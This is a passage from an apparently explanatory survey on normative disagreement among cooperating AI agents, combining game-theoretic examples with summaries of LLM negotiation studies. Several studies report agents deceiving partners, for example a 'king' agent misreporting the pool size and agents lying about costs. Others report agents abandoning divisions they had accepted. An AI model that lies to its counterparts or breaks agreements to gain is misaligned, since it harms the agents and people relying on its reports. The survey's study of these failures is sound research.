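Putting the first equation into the second gives y = (1 − λ) + 0.75λy, and therefore

y = (1 − λ)/(1 − 0.75λ).

X's strategy makes both payoffs equal to 1.25y. The table compares the results with what the players would get by always cooperating.

| λ | Average rounds | Payoff of each player per round | Total for each player | Totals under full cooperation (X, Y) |
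|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.71 | 2.9 | 4, 8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.38 | 3.8 | 10, 20 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.05 | 4.9 | 100, 200 |

A longer game hardly helps, because the players never cooperate in the same round. Y cooperates in the first round while X defects. In the second round X probably cooperates in return, but Y copies X's earlier defection. The players then take turns cooperating for as long as each reciprocates. Y always does, but X reciprocates only with probability 0.75/λ, which is about 76% when λ is 0.99. Once X fails to reciprocate, both players defect for the rest of the game.

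Dimou and McAvoy leave open what happens when both players try to enforce a payoff relation at once. One answer is that the payoffs shrink, because the lines that represent the two players' relations meet only at mutual defection.

Either player could end the deadlock by always cooperating. If X did so, X would get 1 and Y would get 2, and if Y did, each would get 1.25. Both players would do far better in either case than in the deadlock, but each would get more if the other were the one to cooperate.

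The same clash can occur between two agents that both want equal payoffs. Suppose Y's designer thinks that one of Y's units is worth only half of one of X's. On that scale, payoffs are equal when π_X = π_Y/2, which is the fair line of the running example. So Y might play tit-for-tat to equalize payoffs, and the numbers in the table would be the same.

### Normative disagreement

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov et al., 2021) gives an early general account of this problem. In its setting, companies train agents separately and then let them interact. Each agent follows a welfare function, a formula that ranks outcomes for the group, for example by total payoff or by the smaller of the two payoffs. Normative disagreement occurs when the agents' welfare functions are incompatible.

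In the simplest example, two people want to go to a concert together. If both choose Bach, they get 4 and 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. Bach gives the largest total, 5, while Stravinsky is better for the worse-off person. Tossing a coin between the two gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the largest product and so satisfy Nash's rule. If the payoffs were instead 3 and 2 for Bach and 2 and 3 for Stravinsky, a coin toss would satisfy every welfare function that treats the players alike. Reasonable standards can therefore disagree in the original game because its payoffs are asymmetric.

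Some outcomes can't be justified by any reasonable standard of fairness. Given a choice between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), the second player does better under (1, 11), but no impartial welfare function would favour it. An agent can therefore treat some demands as selfish without knowing which standard is right.

Stastny and colleagues tested learning agents in a variant of the Coins game. The two agents can collect a shared coin by stepping on it together, or one of them can take a coin of its own colour alone. Always collecting the shared coins gives the largest total but favours one agent. An agent that also aims to reduce the payoff gap would sometimes let the less favoured agent take its own coin, much as X defects in a quarter of the rounds under equality in the running example.

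The agents played a version of tit-for-tat. Each learned a cooperative policy that maximised its welfare function, and punished the other agent for departing from that policy. One welfare function was the total payoff, and the other was the total payoff minus a penalty for inequality. A score of 0 means cooperation failed, and 1 means the outcome was the best possible by at least one of the two functions.

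| First agent's standard | Second agent: total | Second agent: inequality penalty | Second agent: accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequality penalty | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Agents with different standards scored 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 when they swapped roles, so disagreement alone does not cause failure. The result probably depends on which agent holds which standard. If the less favoured agent wants more equality, the other agent regards the coins it takes as stolen and punishes it. If the favoured agent wants more equality, it would tolerate defections that its partner never commits. In the running example, X and Y would cooperate well if X followed the fair line and Y accepted equality. Unfortunately, designers seem more likely to choose the standard that favours their own agent.

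### Agents that accept more than one standard

Stastny and colleagues use the term "norm-adaptive" for the agents in the table that accept either standard. Each starts with one welfare function from a list. It picks again at random if the other agent seems to be following a different function on the list, and it punishes only behaviour that fits none of them. In the worst pairing, making the second agent adaptive raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69, and making the first one adaptive raised it to 0.91. In the repeated concert game, agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no function in common.

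The weakness is that a stubborn agent can take advantage of a flexible one. If Y accepts both equality and the fair line while X accepts only equality, they end up with equality. X's designer therefore has a reason to leave the fair line off X's list, whatever the designer believes about fairness.

Stastny and colleagues prove that this problem has no complete solution. If each standard is an equilibrium when both agents follow it, then agents that follow different standards can each get at most the lower of their own payoffs under the two. In the running example, X can get at most 1 and Y at most 1.25. If X could get more than 1 by pursuing equality against a Y that follows the fair line, X would have no reason to follow the fair line, and payoffs of 1 and 2 would not be an equilibrium. An agent that does better than this against many kinds of partner must therefore be open to exploitation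 by some of them.

In these experiments, each agent knows the other's rewards, and the designers specify every standard of fairness in advance. By default, agents built on large language models don't know each other's rewards or have a predefined list of standards, but they can talk to each other.

### Equal splits and equal payoffs

Language models often propose splitting goods equally, but equal shares of goods are not the same as equal payoffs. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* proposes, but does not run, a test in which two agents divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. The first agent values each unit of A at 2 and each unit of B at 1, while the second values each unit of A at 1 and each unit of B at 2.

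| Division | Payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Half of each good to each agent | 150, 150 | 300 |
| All of A to the first agent, all of B to the second | 200, 200 | 400 |

Both divisions give equal payoffs, but the one that looks more even leaves each agent with 50 less. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) predicts that language models will choose this division unless the negotiation rules guide them to a different one.

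Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, ran a similar but harder test. Two agents buy resources from a common supply for private projects, each of which needs a particular mix. Each agent can send up to five messages before they both buy at the same time. If together they ask for more of any resource than there is, both get nothing. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 four-round games in total. Each model could find the best joint plan by itself when it knew both agents' projects.

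The agents asked for identical amounts of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds, and 48.8% of those rounds had suboptimal outcomes. Yao, Zou and Hawkins call these equal requests "perfunctory fairness", a shortcut that lets the agents avoid finding out what each of them needs. But going by their results for each pair of models, agents missed the joint optimum in about 48% of all rounds. If both figures count rounds where the agents asked for too much, equal requests led to suboptimal outcomes about as often as unequal ones.

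In 120 further games, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash saw each other's projects from the start, and the share of rounds with a suboptimal equal split fell from 5.0% to 1.7%. This is better evidence that equal splits were a shortcut. The models seem to have used them because they didn't know each other's needs, rather than because they valued equal shares for their own sake. But when agents had reached a suboptimal result that they could have improved, they repeated it unchanged 46.7% of the time, up from 23.1%.

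The agents also rarely took turns at getting the better deal, although this is a natural way to share when each plan favours a different agent. The higher earner changed from one round to the next in 16.3% of cases, and changed every round across all four rounds in only 2.2% of games. These models are smaller or older than the best now available, so the rates may be different for newer models.

*Fair Like Us?* (2026) asked people and language models to rate ways of dividing goods, not to negotiate them. Both groups were most likely to accept envy-free divisions, where nobody would rather have someone else's share. Proportional divisions, where each person gets at least an equal fraction of the total value as that person sees it, came second. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra was the strictest, accepting every envy-free division and almost none that met only certain weaker standards.

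Envy-freeness doesn't require a common unit, because each agent values all the shares on its own scale. But it can't determine which division to choose in the example with goods A and B, because both are envy-free. When the goods go to those who value them most, the first agent values its own share at 200 and the other's at 100. An agent that judges envy very well could still accept the wasteful division.

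### When the agents themselves differ

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) studied what happens as two agents become less alike. Agents running on Google's Gemini Pro played firms that choose how much to produce. A firm with valuation b that produces x earns x·(b − total production). When both valuations were 15, the agents started at 5 units each, the equilibrium for selfish players, and within five rounds cut production to 3.75 each. This raised each firm's payoff from 25 to about 28.

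The agents did not know each other's valuations. Yao, Chen and Zhang conclude from the models' written reasoning that each agent assumed the other's valuation was like its own. The agents still acted symmetrically when their valuations differed slightly, but switched abruptly to acting selfishly once the gap was large enough. Yao, Chen and Zhang explain this switch with a model in which an agent matches the other's quantity until the cost of matching exceeds some tolerance, but they don't report the gap at which the agents switched.

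The agents' reasoning has been described as concerned with fairness, but matching quantities is fairness in conduct rather than in payoffs. If firms with valuations of 15 and 12 each produce 3 units, they earn 27 and 18. Equal conduct also leads to unequal payoffs on the fair line in the donation game. The firms' combined earnings would be highest, at about 56, if the first produced 7.5 units and the second produced nothing, but the second would accept this only in return for a payment.

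In the other game, where agents bid for shares of a resource, the prompt for cooperative play recommended low bids and included instructions to match cooperation and punish exploitation, so at least some of the cooperation came from the prompt. The agents' behavior with unequal valuations is more informative because the published prompts don't cover that case.

Agents can also differ in power. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, four agents take money from a pool that starts at $120. Whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to the original amount, and the pool collapses if they leave less than $12. A "boss" chooses after seeing what the others took, and a "king" can also take everything that remains. In some games the king announces the size of the pool and can lie about it.

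| Dominant agent | Runs that lasted all 12 rounds (average of six models) |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| Boss | 47% |
| King | 23% |
| King who can misreport the pool | 13% |

These losses are much larger than the earlier drops in payoff equality, which averaged at most 20.5%. A measure of equality is of little use for judging a group that has destroyed its income. With GPT-4o-mini and a king, the pool lasted about one round, and the agents' combined payoff fell from 1,032 to 42. Results also differed greatly between models. Agents running on GPT-4o kept the pool going in every run with a king, while those running on GPT-5 never did.

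### Instructions to be fair

In some studies, agents receive a fairness objective before they negotiate. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), agents reached agreement in 750 of 1,080 trials. Agreement was generally more common when agents had a fairness objective than when both were aggressive. *Sharing the Road* (2026) had agents bargain over road space for self-driving and human-driven vehicles in 135 trials. When only one side had the fairness objective, the effect depended on which side had it, as in the Coins experiment. The agents' knowledge of traffic also mattered, because an agent could interpret fairness as making room for different safety needs instead of just giving up space.

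In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had two agents negotiate how to divide hospital beds, drugs and nursing hours among eight patients. They gave one agent an explicit ethical theory, such as utilitarianism or a Rawlsian concern for the worst-off. They gave the other either no theory or a prompt to favour some demographic groups over clinical need. The two sometimes agreed on an allocation that met fairness criteria neither would have met alone, and the first agent partly restrained a biased partner. But even agents with an explicit theory did not consistently follow it, so a designer who writes "maximise the smaller payoff" into a prompt can't assume that the agent will do so.

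None of these experiments directly tests a negotiation between an agent that follows the equality standard and one that follows the fair line. In the traffic studies, an agent is either fair or aggressive, and in the hospital study, the second agent has either no theory or a biased one. The hospital agents also divide resources among patients, so neither gains anything for itself. A direct test would pair agents with the two standards, then swap their roles.

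In commercial negotiations, AI agents can often agree without reaching efficient or fair deals. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) had language models act as buyers and sellers in 160 tasks and found that they reached agreement easily. Claude's deals came within 5% of the largest possible total gain in 21.2% of tasks, and GPT-5.4's in 14.5%. Only 8.5% of tasks for Claude and 8.1% for GPT-5.4 ended in deals that were both efficient and fair.

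The test for a "fair" deal here was lenient, yet most deals failed it. The product of the two sides' shares of the maximum gain had to be at least 0.20, compared with 0.25 for an equal split of the whole gain. One side could therefore take about 72% and the deal would still pass. Both an equal split and the fair line's division in the running example, one third to two thirds, would pass.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had language models bargain over supply contracts and compared the results with a theoretical benchmark in which rational agents agree within two rounds whenever both can gain. It measured the value of deals with and without a penalty for delay. More capable models created more value and more reliably avoided contracts that left them worse off than no deal.

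### Units and baselines

Two agents that both want equality can still clash if they count Y's units differently, which suggests that agents should state their payoff scales as well as their standards. Agents that can make payments also need to agree on the baseline before they discuss the split. Without payments, the baseline matters less, because the fair line passes through full cooperation whatever the baseline is.

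Researchers have tested part of this advice. In the experiment by Yao, Zou and Hawkins, showing agents each other's projects raised their combined payoff from 79.6% to 85.3% of the best possible. In a small trial of 12 games, agents also saw each other's reward functions and reached the joint optimum in 64.6% of rounds, the highest rate in any condition. The experimenters supplied this information, and it was true. None of these studies varied the baseline that agents state or had agents agree on an exchange rate between their payoffs.

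### Checking what the other agent reports

Agents that aim for equal payoffs, like those that aim for equal scores, can gain by lying. Suppose X claims that cooperating costs 1.5 instead of 1. Equal payoffs then seem to require 2y − 1.5x = 3x − y, so X needs to cooperate only two thirds as often as Y. If Y always cooperates, X really gets 1.33 and Y gets 1. With the true cost, each would get 1.25. The lie wouldn't help X under the fair line, which agents can check by counting acts of cooperation.

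Agents that have to rely on reports could check them afterwards. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) builds this check into a game called Trust-and-Split. Each agent receives a private rock-paper-scissors hand that determines how much coins are worth to it. The agents exchange messages, propose a division and then see each other's hands before the next round. This quickly exposes any lie about the value of the coins, but a firm's true costs are rarely revealed so easily.

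Agents also need to check that promises are kept. In *Talk is Cheap*, an automated judge found that agents had abandoned an agreement in 41.7% of the rounds where they asked for more than the supply. Sometimes an agent proposed a division, its partner accepted, and the proposer then ignored the agreement and worked out a new plan. Agents abandoned agreements almost equally often whether or not they could see each other's projects, so honest reporting would not fix this problem.

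### Payments help, but not with the disagreement itself

Payments let X and Y equalize their payoffs without wasting any of the total, but the players still have to choose between 1.5 each and payoffs of 1 and 2. A player who insists on a payment the other won't accept can cause the deal to fail.

*CoopEval* (2026) tests language models with contracts that make players share the benefits of others' cooperation. Each agent proposes a contract, and the agents choose one by approval voting, in which each can vote for any number of proposals. A random draw breaks ties. In a game like the running example, each agent might approve only the contract that favours it, and the draw would decide whose standard of fairness applies. This would still be a large improvement for agents that would otherwise clash.

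Other researchers try to avoid the disagreement through safe Pareto improvements, which are agreements that improve every possible outcome at once. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) explores how AI systems that can base their decisions on each other's inner workings might use such agreements to make failed bargaining less harmful. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), the players write down their moves as they would in the original game, and a binding agreement turns each pair of moves into an outcome that is at least as good for both players and sometimes better.

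The new payoffs must preserve the strategic structure of the game. Each player's old payoff v becomes m·v + b, where m is positive and both m and b are the same for every outcome. The players then have no reason to write down moves other than the ones they would have made, so they can accept the agreement even if they disagree about what those moves would be. In one version of the game of chicken, each driver gets −9 if neither swerves. With payments, the agreement can raise the first driver's payoff for a crash to −6 and leave the second driver's at −9.

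The clash between X and Y has a similar limitation. Suppose X chooses between the equality strategy and tit-for-tat, Y chooses between always cooperating and tit-for-tat, and λ is 0.99. Payoffs of 1 for X and 2 for Y already have the largest total, so the agreement can't change them. X's payoff of 1 lies between its best, 1.25, and its worst, 0.05, and any formula that keeps 1 fixed and raises 0.05 would lower 1.25. X's payoffs therefore can't change. Y's can rise, for instance from 0.05 to 1.35 in a clash, but X would still get only 0.05.

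Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested their methods on 50,000 random games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 moves. Payments made safe improvements much more common and more valuable. But payments also tended to make it harder for players to agree on which improvement to adopt, because a payment can move gains from one player to the other. These results come from calculations about games rather than experiments with negotiating agents.

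### Conceding without inviting exploitation

X can make partial concessions to Y. When λ is at least 0.75, Dimou and McAvoy's method lets X fix Y's lead at any value between 0 (equality) and 1 (Y's lead under full cooperation).

| Y's lead that X enforces | Payoffs if Y always cooperates | Payoffs if Y plays tit-for-tat, λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25, 1.25 | 0.05, 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.13, 1.63 | 0.52, 1.02 |
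| 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |

By conceding completely, X loses 0.25 if Y would have always cooperated and gains 0.95 if Y plays tit-for-tat. X should therefore concede if the chance that Y plays tit-for-tat is more than about one in five. But if Y knows that X reasons this way, Y has a reason to insist on tit-for-tat, because it can then get 2 instead of 1.25.

Y could end the clash by always cooperating, but an X that always defects could then leave Y with −1. Y could instead tolerate one defection in four and punish anything beyond that. This would satisfy an X that sincerely wants equality, but it would also satisfy an X that cares only about its own payoff and has learned to talk about equality.

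The limit that Stastny and colleagues prove suggests a compromise. When the agents disagree, they could settle for the lower of each player's payoffs under the two standards, which is 1 for X and 1.25 for Y. They can reach this exactly if X cooperates in 70% of rounds and Y in 85%. When the other agent also insists, neither then gets more by insisting on its preferred standard (equality for X, the fair line for Y) than by accepting the other's. With a slightly lower fallback, each would get less by insisting. Either agent might still insist in the hope that the other gives way first, but even if both did, they would get much more than 0.05 each. The compromise lowers the total payoff to 2.25, and it hasn't been tested in experiments with language models.

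Language models may currently concede too easily. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that in a trading game, models accepted most offers, while people made strategic concessions out of a sense of fairness. Piche and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, with little reasoning effort, was so cooperative that greedy agents could exploit it. Ordinary reinforcement learning, however, turned cooperative models into greedy ones.

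Piche and colleagues did better with a method called Advantage Alignment, which rewards an agent for helping its partner when the agent has recently done well and for hurting its partner when it has done badly. The agents cooperated with each other and resisted greedy opponents, even ones that trained against them. But in Trust-and-Split, a new hand each round determines who values the coins more, so the advantage evens out over time and the agents never have to choose between equality and the fair line. They learned to tell greed from cooperation, but not from a different idea of fairness, as Y must.
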